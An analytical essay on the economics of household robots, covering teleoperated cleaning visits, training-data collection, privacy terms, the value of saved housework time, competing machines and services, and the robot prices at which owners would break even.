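Xue argues for this approach in general and compares it with Tesla, which sold cars long before they could drive themselves and collected data from customers who were happy to do the driving. Xue partly accepts the objection that a household robot, unlike a car, isn't useful without autonomy, and argues that robots need some basic autonomy before the approach makes economic sense. Until then, the company has to pay people to operate them.

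Supporters reply that data from the early, loss-making visits will lower costs later. At 1,000 visits a week with two robots each, Tau would record 104,000 robot hours a year and lose $1.3 million, or $12.50 an hour. If a year of that data let one operator run five robots, the wage cost would fall from $20 to $4 per robot hour, saving about $1.7 million a year at the same scale. The total cost of a robot hour would be $26.50, which is $3.50 below the $30 fee. Engineers and computing would cost much more than the $1.3 million, but a company could spread that expense over many cities.

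Meeting its target would also give Tau a lot of data by the field's standards, about twelve years' worth annually. The largest humanoid dataset available in 2025 held about one year's worth, compared with 100,000 years for language models, according to Ken Goldberg in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. The visits Tau had made by November would add less than three weeks. Tau would lead in humanoid data but would still be catching up with Physical Intelligence, which by late 2025 had already trained on tens of thousands of hours from several kinds of robot.

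Sunday has some of the best evidence on whether more data reduces the need for help. A version of its model trained without any of the company's large early dataset folded clothes successfully in 96% of attempts in places where it had trained and 14% elsewhere. With about an eighth of the dataset, success in unfamiliar places rose to 90%, and with all of it to 100%, in 50 attempts at each stage. Varied data clearly helped a great deal, but the first eighth raised success by 76 percentage points and the rest by only ten, so data from a thousandth kitchen will probably help Tau much less than data from its tenth.

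Sunday also got its data without sending robots to anyone. It shipped gloves, which record hand movements and cost roughly $200, to more than 2,000 paid contributors working across some 500 homes, according to Humanoid.Guide. Excluding the contributors' pay, two thousand of these gloves would cost about $400,000, as much as the eight robots that made up Tau's entire fleet in August. The gloves convert human movements into robot movements with about 90% fidelity, according to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*. Sacra also reports that Figure is collecting video of people across a landlord's 100,000 homes.

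Data collected with gloves can't show how a robot goes wrong or how an operator corrects it, so data from real visits should keep some extra value. I doubt it is worth subsidizing visits indefinitely, though. If cheaper ways of collecting data work nearly as well, Tau will have to raise its prices or spend less on wages, and the $100 charge for a one-off visit may be an early sign of this.

### Privacy, distance and the minivan

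The discount only makes sense for households that don't mind being filmed. Tau's customers give it a perpetual licence to the footage, including unblurred faces. They can ask Tau to delete the footage, but Tau can't remove its effect from a model it has already trained. Robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, which leaves some of the least pleasant cleaning undone. It also creates gaps in the training data, so those rooms may be the last ones robots learn to clean without an operator.

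Other companies make different privacy promises. Operators of Isaac 0 see only limited camera feeds and hear nothing, according to Trend Hunter. 1X has promised not to save personal data from its training sessions, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. But Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* says 1X records the process for future learning. Both could be true if 1X removes personal details before saving the recordings, but a buyer would want to know how it does this.

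Hiring operators in a lower-wage country at $5 an hour would cut the cost of having one operator per robot from $40 to $10 per human-equivalent hour. But distance makes the controls less responsive. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel through optical fibre from San Francisco to Manila and back. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers more than 5 centimetres in that time, so the operator has to slow down near anything fragile. If this lowered the speed ratio from 0.5 to 0.4, the operator would still cost only $12.50 per human-equivalent hour.

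Trust is probably a bigger obstacle to using operators abroad than delay is. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau promises to send the live feed only to an operator station inside its own building, so Tau would have to change its terms before moving the work abroad. Some customers who accept an operator a few miles away would presumably refuse one in another country, where complaining or suing might be harder.

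Robots would still have transport costs if they no longer needed an operator. A human cleaner travels to the apartment alone, but staff bring Tau's robots by minivan. If each visit takes an hour of delivery work at $20, transport for two robots costs $10 per robot hour on a one-hour visit and $3.33 on a three-hour visit. At a speed ratio of 0.25, even $3.33 per robot hour adds about $13 to each human-equivalent hour. Longer visits therefore cost less per hour, but Tau's terms require an adult to be at home throughout, and few people want to spend three hours every week waiting for a robot to finish.

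Local rules could add to the cost as Tau expands around the Bay Area. KQED reports that San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, has told its staff to draft an ordinance requiring companies to buy permits before using humanoids commercially. A robot that stays in its owner's home doesn't need the minivan, and probably doesn't need a permit, but the owner needs enough housework to justify buying it.

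## How much is the housework worth that a robot could take over?

Two average Americans sharing a home spend about 17 hours a week on cooking, cleaning, dishes and laundry. No robot yet does all these chores competently, but one that did might take over eight of those hours and save its owners about seven, once you subtract the time they spend looking after it. For most families, that saving is worth between $5,000 and $9,000 a year.

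### How many hours a robot could take over

The American Time Use Survey records how people spent one day, counting only their main activity at each moment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the 2025 averages for everyone aged 15 and over, including people who did no housework that day. The table converts these averages to weekly hours for a home with two average people. The shares a robot could take over are estimates. Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

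| Chore | Hours a week, one person | Hours a week, two people | Share a capable robot could do | Hours taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and tidying | 2.3 | 4.6 | 60% | 2.8 |
| Laundry | 1.2 | 2.4 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Dishes and kitchen clean-up | 1.1 | 2.1 | 80% | 1.7 |
| Putting away food and other items | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Cooking | 3.9 | 7.8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Total | 8.7 | 17.4 | 47% | 8.1 |

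Cooking affects the total most and is the hardest to estimate. If a robot did none of it, the eight hours would fall to 6.6, and if it did half, they would rise to 10.5. Robots have so far shown they can do only parts of cooking, and some people enjoy it, so assuming a robot would do 20% seems generous enough.

AI experts have made similar guesses. Scimex's *AI could help us cut down 39% of our chores* describes a study that asked 29 experts in the UK and 36 in Japan how much of each domestic task could be automated within ten years. On average, they expected automation to take over 44% of the time spent on housework but only 28% of the time spent on care work, according to the University of Oxford (2023). However, the housework figure includes grocery shopping, which they thought was the easiest task to automate, and online ordering can do much of that without a robot in the house.

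People would still have to decide what needs doing. They each spend 1.2 hours a week on household management, such as planning and paying bills. Childcare would also remain. On days when people look after children in their household, they spend an average of 2.1 hours on it, and a robot can't usefully take over reading to a child or playing with one. People would also have to clear floors for the robot, give it instructions and check its work. At ten minutes a day, that takes 1.2 hours a week, which reduces the saving from 8.1 hours to about seven.

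The survey measures the housework people do, which may be less than they would like done. Employed parents whose youngest child is under six spend 24 minutes a day on housework such as cleaning and laundry, compared with 25 minutes for employed people without children at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in primary activities for the civilian population*. Young children create more housework, so these parents presumably leave more of it undone. A robot might give them a cleaner house instead of more free time, and a cleaner house is harder to price.

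Women would gain most of the free time. American women do 2.7 times as much housework as men. In the UK, men of working age spend about half as much time as women on unpaid domestic work, and in Japan 18% as much, according to Scimex. But in a YouGov poll of 1,247 American adults in January 2025, 43% of men were interested in having a household robot, compared with 33% of women.

### Three prices for an hour

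American maids and housekeeping cleaners earned a median of $17.07 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. The median was $13.84 in May 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it rose by 23% in four years. Most work in places like hotels and hospitals. Only 228,000 of the 926,000 work mainly for private households, according to ISSA's *$17 Billion U.S. Residential Maid Services Industry Continues to Grow*, and 20% to 30% of residential cleaning revenue is unreported cash. The official wage is therefore only a rough guide to what a cleaner earns in someone's home.

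Households pay about twice that wage. Taskrabbit's *How Much Does House Cleaning Cost?*, a guide from an online marketplace for odd jobs, gives an average of $33 an hour for February 2026. Averages are higher in big cities, such as $51 in the San Francisco Bay Area and $58 in Boston. The extra money has to cover travel between homes, insurance, the marketplace's fee and hours without a booking. A family can avoid some of these costs by finding its own cleaner. Cleaners who advertise on Care.com ask an average of $21.29 an hour, according to *How much does house cleaning cost in every state?*.

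For a family that does its own chores, the robot is worth whatever they would pay to have the time back, rather than either of those prices. The US Department of Transportation has long valued an hour of personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly income, which put it at about $14 in 2020, according to WOSU (2020).

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) estimates that customers of the ride-hailing company Lyft valued an hour of their time at about $19. Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times that customers saw. Across more than 14 million observations, an extra minute of waiting put off as many customers as an extra 32 cents on the fare. If the value of an hour has since risen by a quarter, roughly in line with prices, it is now about $24.

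People would probably pay more to avoid an hour of waiting for a car than an hour of folding laundry, which they can do in front of the television. Lyft riders valued their time 50% more in the rush hour than at quieter times, according to the University of Chicago's *For Lyft users, time is money*, but most chores can wait for a quieter time. The consulting firm Altman Solon surveyed more than 1,000 Americans for *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), and 61% said they would pay at most $14 for each hour that a home robot saved them.

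| Basis for the price | Price per hour | Value of seven hours a week, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most that 61% of Americans would pay (November 2025) | $14 | $5,100 |
| Cleaner's median wage (2025) | $17 | $6,200 |
| Lyft experiments, adjusted for inflation | $24 | $8,700 |
| Average price to the household (February 2026) | $33 | $12,000 |

The $12,000 is realistic only for a family that would otherwise pay someone for all seven hours. A more typical weekly cleaning visit lasts perhaps three hours and costs about $5,100 a year. The family saves none of that unless it can cancel the cleaner, and it still needs one if the robot mops the floors but can't scrub the shower. Sacra's *Household robots must replace paid hours* likewise argues that a robot has to take over enough chores to replace a cleaning visit.

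### Few families pay for cleaning now

Sacra compares NEO's subscription of $5,988 a year with the $10,000 to $12,000 that a housekeeper costs. Few American families spend close to that on cleaning. About 16% of households use a cleaning service, twice the share in 2012, according to *U.S. Residential Maid Services Industry Is Now Worth $17 Billion*, from the research firm Marketdata. The industry's 2025 revenue of $17.2 billion, divided among some 21 million customers, comes to about $820 each, or four or five visits a year at the average price of $180. Even if 30% of the true total was paid in cash and is missing from the revenue figure, the average is under $1,200.

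The hourly price of a cleaner explains much of this. The average American wage was $69,770 a year in May 2025, or about $34 an hour for full-time work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). After tax, an average earner has to work more than an hour to pay for an hour of cleaning at $33. Hiring a cleaner makes more sense for people who earn well above the average, and Marketdata estimates that households become likely to use a cleaning service at an income of about $80,000.

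Even people who can afford to buy themselves free time often don't. The psychologist Ashley Whillans and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 adults in four countries and found that less than a third spent money to free up time, according to Quartz. Among 818 Dutch millionaires, only a little more than half did, according to Popular Science. When the researchers asked another 98 people how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2% said they would use it to save time.

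People who do buy time seem glad they did. The researchers gave 60 working adults in Canada $40 to spend on saving time and another $40 to spend on things. The participants felt happier and less stressed after saving time than after buying things. Families may therefore undervalue a home robot until they have lived with one. But a company has to sell them the robot first, so the lower figures in the table are the safer guide to early sales.

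### An hour and ten minutes of work a day

Eight hours of housework a week is about 70 minutes a day. A robot as fast as a person would be idle for the rest of the day, while its owner kept paying the subscription or the robot kept losing value.

Today's robots can be too slow to finish these chores while their owners are out. The hypothetical robot from earlier sections does 0.225 hours of a person's work in each hour, so it would need just over five hours a day, which fits into an ordinary working day. A robot that worked at 0.15 times a person's speed, which is about how fast Memo folds, and did 90% of the work acceptably would need 8.6 hours, so it would not finish if its owners were away for eight.

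Chores are also spread unevenly over time. Only 16% of people do laundry on a given day, and those who do spend about an hour on it. Dishes pile up after dinner, when the family is home and may want the robot out of the way. During a two-week holiday there is almost no housework to do, but the household still pays the robot's fixed costs.

A robot with few skills can take over much less housework. If it only folds clothes, and folding takes a third of the time people spend on laundry, the two-person home has about 41 hours of work for it a year. This may be too high, because the survey's laundry time probably includes ironing and trips to the laundromat. Three loads a week with five minutes of folding each come to 13 hours a year. At $14 to $24 an hour, perfect folding is worth about $180 to $1,000 a year.

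Someone who lives alone has about four hours of work a week for the robot, half as much as the couple. The Federal Reserve's *Living Arrangements and Care Work* shows that 87% of American adults lived with someone else in 2025, so most potential buyers are in larger households.

### What people would pay for the robot

Surveys in the US and Germany give very similar results at high prices. The German figures are from Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, as reported by Matta in *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt*. The American figure for $5,000 is based on the assumption that everyone who didn't rule out paying more than that would pay more.

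| Price of the robot | Americans willing to pay it (November 2025) | Germans willing to pay it (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Some price | Up to 75% | 43% |
| 5,000 dollars or euros | About 31% | 28% |
| 10,000 dollars or euros | About 5% | 5% |

Doubling the price from €5,000 to €10,000 would lose a maker more than four in five German buyers, cutting its revenue from €140,000 to €50,000 for every 100 Germans. YouGov found even lower willingness to pay in January 2025, when 52% of Americans would pay no more than $1,000. Among people earning over $80,000, 38% would pay between $1,001 and $5,000, compared with 14% of those earning under $40,000.

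Even if only 5% of the roughly 130 million American households paid $10,000 for a robot, makers could sell 6.5 million. The 10,000 people who put down deposits on NEO are about 0.15% of that number. Low willingness to pay therefore limits how many households can eventually own a robot more than it limits sales in the first few years.

Altman Solon calculates that saving six hours a week at $14 an hour is worth nearly $5,000 a year, about the most that most people would pay for a robot. The exact product is $4,368. The firm calls this scenario conservative, but 54% of respondents expected to save six hours or less and 61% would pay $14 an hour or less, so for many of them both numbers are maximums. The firm also compares one year's benefit with the price of a machine that should last for several. A buyer who expected to gain $4,368 a year and refused to pay more than $5,000 would be requiring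 the robot to pay for itself within 14 months.

That caution is reasonable when nobody knows how well the robot will work or how long it will last. In YouGov's poll, 49% of people worried about reliability and performance, 48% about privacy and 43% about their family's safety. People may also expect a discount because a machine does the work. *Willingness-to-pay for robot-delivered tourism and hospitality services*, an online survey of 1,573 people from 99 countries, found two groups. One would pay nearly as much for a robot's service as for a person's, while the other expected deep discounts.

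Purchases of simpler machines are better evidence than answers about a robot that respondents have never used. In 2017, 15% of Germans had a household robot and another 42% could imagine using one (Bitkom, *Haushaltsroboter erobern das Eigenheim*, 2017). By 2026, 33% used a robot vacuum, up seven percentage points in two years (Bitkom, *Smart Home*, 2026). In October, 26 million people had a robot at home that vacuumed, cleaned windows or mowed the lawn (Bitkom, *Ein Drittel gibt Haushaltsrobotern Namen*, 2026). So after nine years, perhaps half of the interest had turned into ownership, for machines that often cost a few hundred euros. A $20,000 robot will surely spread more slowly.

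Household appliances can still leave people with a lot of work. Most American homes have a dishwasher, yet people still average about an hour a week each on kitchen clean-up, because someone has to clear the table, load and empty the machine, and wipe the counters. A robot that did those jobs would be worth more in a home with a dishwasher than the owners might guess from their time at the sink.

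Demand also depends on which chores the robot can do. Among Germans who could imagine having a humanoid, 87% would use it for tidying, 73% for cleaning and 64% for loading and emptying the dishwasher. Only 49% would use it for washing or folding laundry, even though folding is the chore that robots do most reliably. Americans put floors first, at 93%, though laundry was close behind at 86%.

### Older and disabled people

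The human-equivalent hour is a poor measure of what help is worth to someone who can't do a chore. An able-bodied person picks up a dropped phone in five seconds, while a robot might take a minute. But the robot is a great improvement for someone who can't bend down and may otherwise have to wait for a carer to visit.

A robot may also do chores that the household already pays an aide to do. If an aide charges $30 an hour and spends five hours a week on laundry, dishes and cleaning, those chores cost $7,800 a year. As with a cleaner, the household saves this money only if the aide can make fewer or shorter visits. An aide who still comes every morning to help with washing and dressing may charge for the same minimum visit.

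Relatives would save time too. On an average day in 2025, 5.7% of Americans helped an adult who lived elsewhere, spending about an hour and ten minutes on it. Those who travelled to help people in other households spent another 39 minutes travelling. A robot that changed an older woman's sheets could save her daughter the trip, although the mother might prefer the visit.

The largest possible benefit is letting people live at home longer. If a care home costs $4,000 a month more than living at home, delaying the move by six months saves $24,000, more than the price of a NEO. But people usually move because of falls, confusion or missed medicine, and doing their laundry doesn't prevent any of these. To delay the move, the robot would have to notice danger and help with it, which is much harder than housework.

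Despite these sums, only 26% of Americans aged 55 and over were interested in a household robot, half the share among those under 35. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports that trust in robots for caregiving remains low. However, among German users of smart-home devices, 40% of those aged 65 and over want the technology to help them live independently for longer, compared with 8% of users of all ages.

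Japan may need the help most. It could be short of around 570,000 care workers by 2040, according to Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*. The article describes a survey of 4,890 older people, relatives, care staff and robot developers, most of whom were open to home-care robots as long as the robots were safe and protected privacy. If no carer is available at any price, a family can't use a carer's wage to estimate what a robot is worth.

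### Where cleaners are cheap

A robot costs about the same to build wherever it is used, but the price of the housework it could take over varies by location. At the Bay Area's $51 an hour, seven hours a week of paid cleaning costs about $18,600 a year. In China, X Square and 58.com charge $22 for a three-hour visit by a human cleaner and a robot. At that rate, seven hours a week would cost about $2,700 a year for both the cleaner and the robot. The companies may be subsidising the price to collect data, so the gap could be smaller without the subsidy.

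Low local wages reduce what a robot's housework is worth even to families rich enough to buy one, because they can hire a cleaner for a small fraction of what they earn. A manager who earns $30 an hour in a city where cleaners charge $3 can hire someone for the full seven hours a week at $1,100 a year, and that person can also climb stairs, scrub the shower and cook. The manager's time is worth as much as an American's, but the cleaner's rate sets the value of the housework.

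Home robots should therefore sell first where labour is expensive and workers are scarce, even though many of the cheapest models come from China. Chinese makers can still find buyers in China if robot prices fall far enough or cleaners' wages there rise. American cleaners' pay rose by about 5% a year between 2021 and 2025, and each rise makes a robot at the same price slightly better value for a family that would otherwise hire a cleaner.

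## Could a simpler machine or an outside service do the chores for less?

An outside service can do laundry for less than a humanoid, and a simpler machine can clean floors for less. Wash-and-fold services usually charge $20 to $50 for 20 pounds of clothes, and a robot vacuum can cost less than $1,000. A $20,000 humanoid would have to do about six chores well to be a better buy than a set of simpler machines.

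### How a cheaper rival limits the price

A family that values its time at $24 an hour would pay up to about $8,700 a year for a humanoid that saved seven hours a week. If a robot vacuum and a small wheeled robot could save three of those hours, the family would have no reason to pay more for a humanoid to save them than the two machines cost. That is roughly $2,240 a year for a good vacuum and an Isaac 1, if they last four years. The other four hours are still worth about $5,000 a year, so the most the family would pay for the humanoid falls to about $7,200 a year.

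A human cleaner, at about $33 an hour, limits the price in the same way. For some chores, a machine or a laundry service brings the maximum price down further.

### What one load of laundry costs

Laundromats charge between $1 and $3.50 a pound to wash, dry and fold clothes that customers drop off, according to American Coin-Op's 2026 trade survey, *Performance Under Pressure*. With pickup and delivery, the usual price is $1.50 to $2.50 a pound, and most orders come back within 24 to 48 hours (HomeGuide's *How much does laundry service cost?*). One service, NoScrubs, returns a standard load of about 20 pounds in as little as four hours.

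The table compares prices for a 20-pound weekly load. The assumed load contains 30 garments, twice as many as the one timed earlier, and takes a person half an hour of work, including ten minutes of folding.

| Option | Time | Cost of the load | Work left for the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it at home | 30 min | $7–12 of the owner's time | All of it |
| Laundromat, drop-off | Varies | $20–70 | Two trips, putting clothes away |
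| Laundry service with pickup | 4–48 hours | $30–50 | Bagging, putting clothes away |
| Isaac 0 | 30–90 min to fold a load | $38 | Everything except folding |
| Isaac 1, laundry only | Not published | $38 | Running the washer and dryer |
| Isaac 1, also tidying and making beds | Not published | $8 | Running the washer and dryer |
| Tau's robot at $30 an hour | 3–5 robot hours | $90–153 | Staying at home throughout |
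| Hypothetical $20,000 robot, one household | 2.2 robot hours | $14 | None, if it works as assumed |
| The same robot, shared by five apartments | 2.2 robot hours | $3–8 | None, if it works as assumed |

Only the laundromat and laundry-service prices include water, detergent and electricity. The Isaac figures spread the purchase price over four years and include no repair costs. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* mentions a two-year warranty for the Isaac 0. If the robot lasted only that long, folding the load would cost $77.

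Doing the laundry at home is the cheapest option for a family today. Paying $30 to $50 to save perhaps 20 minutes makes sense only for people who value their time very highly, have no washing machine or can't do the work themselves. Many of these people would find a laundry service easier than a robot, because it needs no space at home and someone else deals with the mistakes.

The two Isaac 1 rows show how much the cost of a chore depends on what else the robot does. Popa reports that it picks up dirty clothes, folds and puts away clean ones, makes beds and tidies shoes and toys, but doesn't load or run the washer. It therefore does about 24 of the 30 minutes of laundry work. If it also makes one bed and tidies one bedroom every day, laundry is about a fifth of its work and should account for about a fifth of its cost. Weave's optional $99 monthly membership, which The Gadgeteer describes,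 would raise the $8 figure to $13.

Folding robots make more financial sense in a laundromat than in a home. If an Isaac 0 folded 3,000 loads a year, its purchase price would add only 67 cents to each, compared with $38 in a home that does one load a week. But the customer wouldn't save much, because ten minutes of folding costs the laundromat about $2.80 in wages. Laundry workers earn $16.78 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 51-6011.00*.

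### Sharing one robot

Like a robot in a laundromat, a shared robot can work more hours than a single home needs. If five apartments in one building each used the hypothetical robot for 1,000 hours a year, it would run almost 14 hours a day. The cost of a human-equivalent hour would fall from $27 to about $6 if the robot lasted the same number of years regardless of use, or to about $16 if half of its fixed cost came from wear.

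A shared robot also has to use the elevator and get through locked doors, or someone has to move it. In an eight-hour working day it could do the chores for fewer than three of the five apartments, so it would have to work in the others during the evening, when it would be in the way, or overnight.

Wages and slow work have so far cancelled this advantage for services that take a robot from one building to another. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reports that Tau admits its robots are slower than a human cleaner. Tau's one-hour visits are too short to wash and dry a load of laundry, so the customer would have to do that before the robot arrived. Gatsby's $150 covers the whole apartment, but its first paid visit lasted three hours, and one load of laundry could take all of that time.

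X Square's wheeled, two-armed robot is much cheaper to hire. Hu (2026), in *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, reports that a visit costs about the same as one from an ordinary cleaner on the same platform. The robot took six minutes to arrange four books, a speed ratio of 0.04 if a person needs 15 seconds. It can't sweep or mop. X Square had received more than 400 orders, but a supervisor said most customers were people interested in robots, including some making videos and parents who wanted their children to see one. So the orders are weak evidence that people would hire it for the cleaning.

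### Laundroid and FoldiMate

Companies have tried to sell laundry-folding machines before. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers designed Laundroid, a cabinet that was supposed to wash, dry, iron and fold clothes. The company partnered with Panasonic and the housebuilder Daiwa House and raised $89 million (Rehn, *Requiem for an innovation*). In April 2019 it filed for bankruptcy, owing 2.25 billion yen ($20.1 million) to 200 creditors (Engadget, 2019).

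Laundroid was slow and unreliable. It took up to ten minutes to fold a shirt, according to Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019), so 30 garments could have taken five hours. Rehn adds that its cameras failed on a reporter's T-shirt because the shirt was black.

Even a perfect Laundroid would have been poor value. According to Electronics360, the first version cost about $16,000, and Seven Dreamers then planned one for about $2,000 that only sorted and folded. A family that washes three loads a week spends 13 hours a year folding, which is worth $312 at $24 an hour, so the first version would take 51 years to pay for itself and the second more than six.

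FoldiMate, a rival machine, had a target price of less than $1,000 (Digital Trends' *The startup behind the world's first laundry robot has folded*), which a household might plausibly have paid. Its makers showed a working prototype in January 2019, but the machine never reached the shops. The owner had to stand beside it and clip in each garment by hand, which took away part of the benefit. If clipping takes 5 seconds and folding by hand takes 20, FoldiMate would have saved the same family just under ten hours a year.

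Isaac 0 is far better at folding than Laundroid was, and a remote operator can help it when it gets stuck. But at $7,999, it would take about 26 years to pay for itself by folding those three loads. Even if that folding is worth about $1,000 a year, the previous section's highest estimate, it would take eight years. Weave seems to have recognised the problem, since Isaac 1 does more chores for the same price.

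### Robot vacuums, with and without an arm

The robot vacuum is the single-purpose machine that succeeded. iRobot sold more than 50 million Roombas, which Asplund attributes to their simple job, their low price and how little people had to change their habits to use them. Robot vacuums and mops are still the only autonomous robots that most American households with a home robot use, according to The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026). Despite those sales, iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

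Roborock's Saros Z70 is a robot vacuum with a small folding arm that picks up socks and slippers and carries them to places the owner has marked on a map. On 28 November 2026 it was on sale for $949.98, down from $1,699.99, according to Vacuum Wars' *Roborock Saros Z70 review*. TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review* praises its cleaning but finds it hard to recommend the model for its arm.

The arm also makes the Z70 a worse vacuum, an example of how adding a second job to a machine can make it worse at the first. The arm takes up so much space that Roborock had to fit a much smaller dustbin and brush, and RTINGS's *Roborock Saros Z70 vs Saros 10R* rates the 10R, an almost identical model without an arm, as the better cleaner. The 10R is the better choice for an owner with few socks lying around.

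The same is true on a larger scale in factories. Edwards reports that humanoids in the best demonstrations sort about 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialised robots sort 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

### The case for a human shape

Supporters of humanoids point out that people built homes for human bodies. NEO's legs should let it use stairs, and its height and arms suit doorways, cabinets, counters and shelves. Elon Musk goes furthest and envisions humanoids as assistants for almost everything.

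Stairs are the only argument for legs. A wheeled robot with two arms and a body that rises can reach the same shelves as a legged one, and most of the chores in an apartment are on one floor. A family in a two-storey house could buy an Isaac 1 for each floor for $15,998, which is less than the price of one NEO. Tau's legged robots can't climb stairs yet, so for now their customers have the disadvantages of legs without the main benefit.

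Another argument for a general-purpose robot is that a factory could make one design in huge numbers instead of a dozen specialised machines in smaller numbers. Edwards argues that scale lowers the cost of components and spreads engineering costs over more robots, and expects Tesla's experience with cars to bring Optimus to a viable price years before its competitors. I find this the best argument for a general-purpose robot, but it applies equally to one with wheels instead of legs.

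### Rodney Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His two main objections in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) are about hands and legs.

The first is that robots can't learn human dexterity from video, because people rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

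Brooks is probably right about matches, but many chores seem to need much less dexterity. Physical Intelligence passed most of Holson's challenges with cameras and two-fingered grippers. This weakens both Brooks's objection to home robots in general and the case for human-like hands, which are among the most expensive parts of a humanoid.

Brooks's second objection, which Holson shares, is that walking robots are dangerous when they fall. The danger grows quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall, wide and deep is eight times as heavy and takes eight times the energy to move in the same way. So even if a small humanoid seems harmless, a full-sized one may not be. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized robot while it walks, which is impossible in most kitchens.

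This calculation assumes the larger robot keeps the same proportions. NEO is light for its height of 5 feet 6 inches, and its soft body should make a collision less painful, but the robot could still badly hurt a toddler.

A commenter from Agility, which makes Digit, replied under the essay that industrial robots commonly work behind barriers, so humanoids can do the same for now. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a Digit that could safely leave its enclosure "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered, "Please don't hold your breath". The 24 months run until about autumn 2027, so it's too early to tell who is right. Agility's plan covers industrial sites, though, and a family can't put a barrier around a robot that is loading the dishwasher.

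Legs also add to the price and use energy. Isaac 1 costs less partly because it doesn't need the expensive actuators that legs require, according to PYMNTS. It runs for about eight hours on a charge, compared with four for NEO, although battery size may explain some of the difference. Brooks expects that within 15 years most robots that people call humanoids will have wheels, and often simple grippers.

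### How many chores make a humanoid cheaper?

Cleaning and tidying, laundry, and dishes make up 6.4 of the estimated 8.1 hours a week of housework that a robot could take over in a two-person home. According to Asplund, The Bot Company and Sunday are both betting that the first successful home robots will do just one frequent job well, such as picking up toys. Kyle Vogt, who runs The Bot Company, argues that a success rate of 90% to 99% is enough, since a failure only leaves a toy on the floor.

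Two simpler machines, an Isaac 1 and a Saros Z70, together cost about $8,950 and are meant to do four chores: floors, tidying, beds and most of the laundry. NEO, a general robot, costs about $11,050 more, so to be the better buy it would have to be worth about $2,760 more a year over four years.

NEO therefore has to match the simpler machines at all four chores and do enough extra work to cover the difference in cost. For an owner who values an hour at $24, the extra work has to come to 2.2 hours a week. Dishes would provide 1.7 hours and simple cooking another 1.6, so NEO would have to do both, bringing the total to six chores. For an owner who values an hour at $14, the extra work has to come to 3.8 hours a week. Dishes and cooking fall half an hour short of that, so NEO would have to take on a seventh chore, such as scrubbing the bathroom.

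If a humanoid cost $10,000, it would need to provide only about $260 more in value a year than the two simpler machines, and doing the dishes would easily cover that. Software updates could also change the comparison after purchase. Sacra's *Weave's laundry lead under threat* argues that once a general robot folds well enough, households will have little reason to buy a dedicated laundry machine.

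A humanoid's failure at dishes would matter more than its failure at vacuuming. If it vacuums badly, its owner can buy a robot vacuum for less than $1,000. If it can't do dishes, simple cooking alone, at 1.6 hours a week, wouldn't cover the humanoid's extra cost.

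## At what price and speed does a robot pay for itself?

A $20,000 home robot that saves seven hours of housework a week costs about $20 for each hour saved, so it pays for itself if the owner values an hour at more than that. If it saves only three hours a week, the cost rises to about $46 an hour. Speed hardly changes these figures as long as the robot can finish its chores in the time it has. But a robot hired at $30 an hour has to work about as fast as a person to match the average price of a cleaner.

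### What an owner pays for each saved hour

Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years and needs maintenance worth 10% of its price each year. The owner pays $4,000 a year for the machine and $2,000 for maintenance. If the robot saves seven hours a week, or 364 a year, each hour saved costs about $16.50. If it saves only three hours a week, each costs about $38.50.

A family that buys the robot with a five-year loan at 8% also pays about $870 a year in interest, which adds $2.40 to the cost of each saved hour if the robot saves seven hours a week. Electricity and broken glasses add roughly another $1.50 if the robot costs 30 cents an hour to run, works at a quarter of a person's speed and does 90% of its work acceptably. The total is then $20.40 per saved hour.

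The seven hours saved each week already allow for ten minutes a day of the owner's time. If the robot needed 20 minutes a day instead, it would save 5.8 hours a week at about $24 an hour. For a robot that saves three hours a week, the same extra ten minutes a day would take away more than a third of the benefit and raise the cost to about $75 an hour.

The maintenance figure may be too high for the early years. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO's price includes a three-year warranty. If the warranty covers worn parts as well as defects, the owner pays for maintenance only in the last two years, and each hour saved costs about $17. If the robot fails for good just after the warranty ends, each hour saved costs about $22. Both figures are close enough to $20 that the warranty matters less than how many hours the robot saves.

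### Break-even prices

The break-even price is the price at which the time a robot saves is worth as much as the robot costs over its life. The table uses the same five-year life, 8% loan, 10% maintenance and $1.50 of running costs.

| Value of an hour | 1 hour saved a week | 3 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 (most that 61% of Americans would pay) | $1,900 | $5,700 | $9,500 | $13,300 |
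| $17 (cleaner's median wage) | $2,300 | $7,000 | $11,700 | $16,400 |
| $24 (Lyft experiments, adjusted) | $3,400 | $10,200 | $17,000 | $23,900 |
| $33 (average price of a cleaner) | $4,800 | $14,300 | $23,900 | $33,400 |

NEO's $20,000 price is below the break-even price in only three of the 16 cases. In all three, the robot must save at least five hours a week, which no home robot has yet been shown to do. Isaac 1, at $7,999, needs to save only three hours a week to break even for an owner who values each hour at $24.

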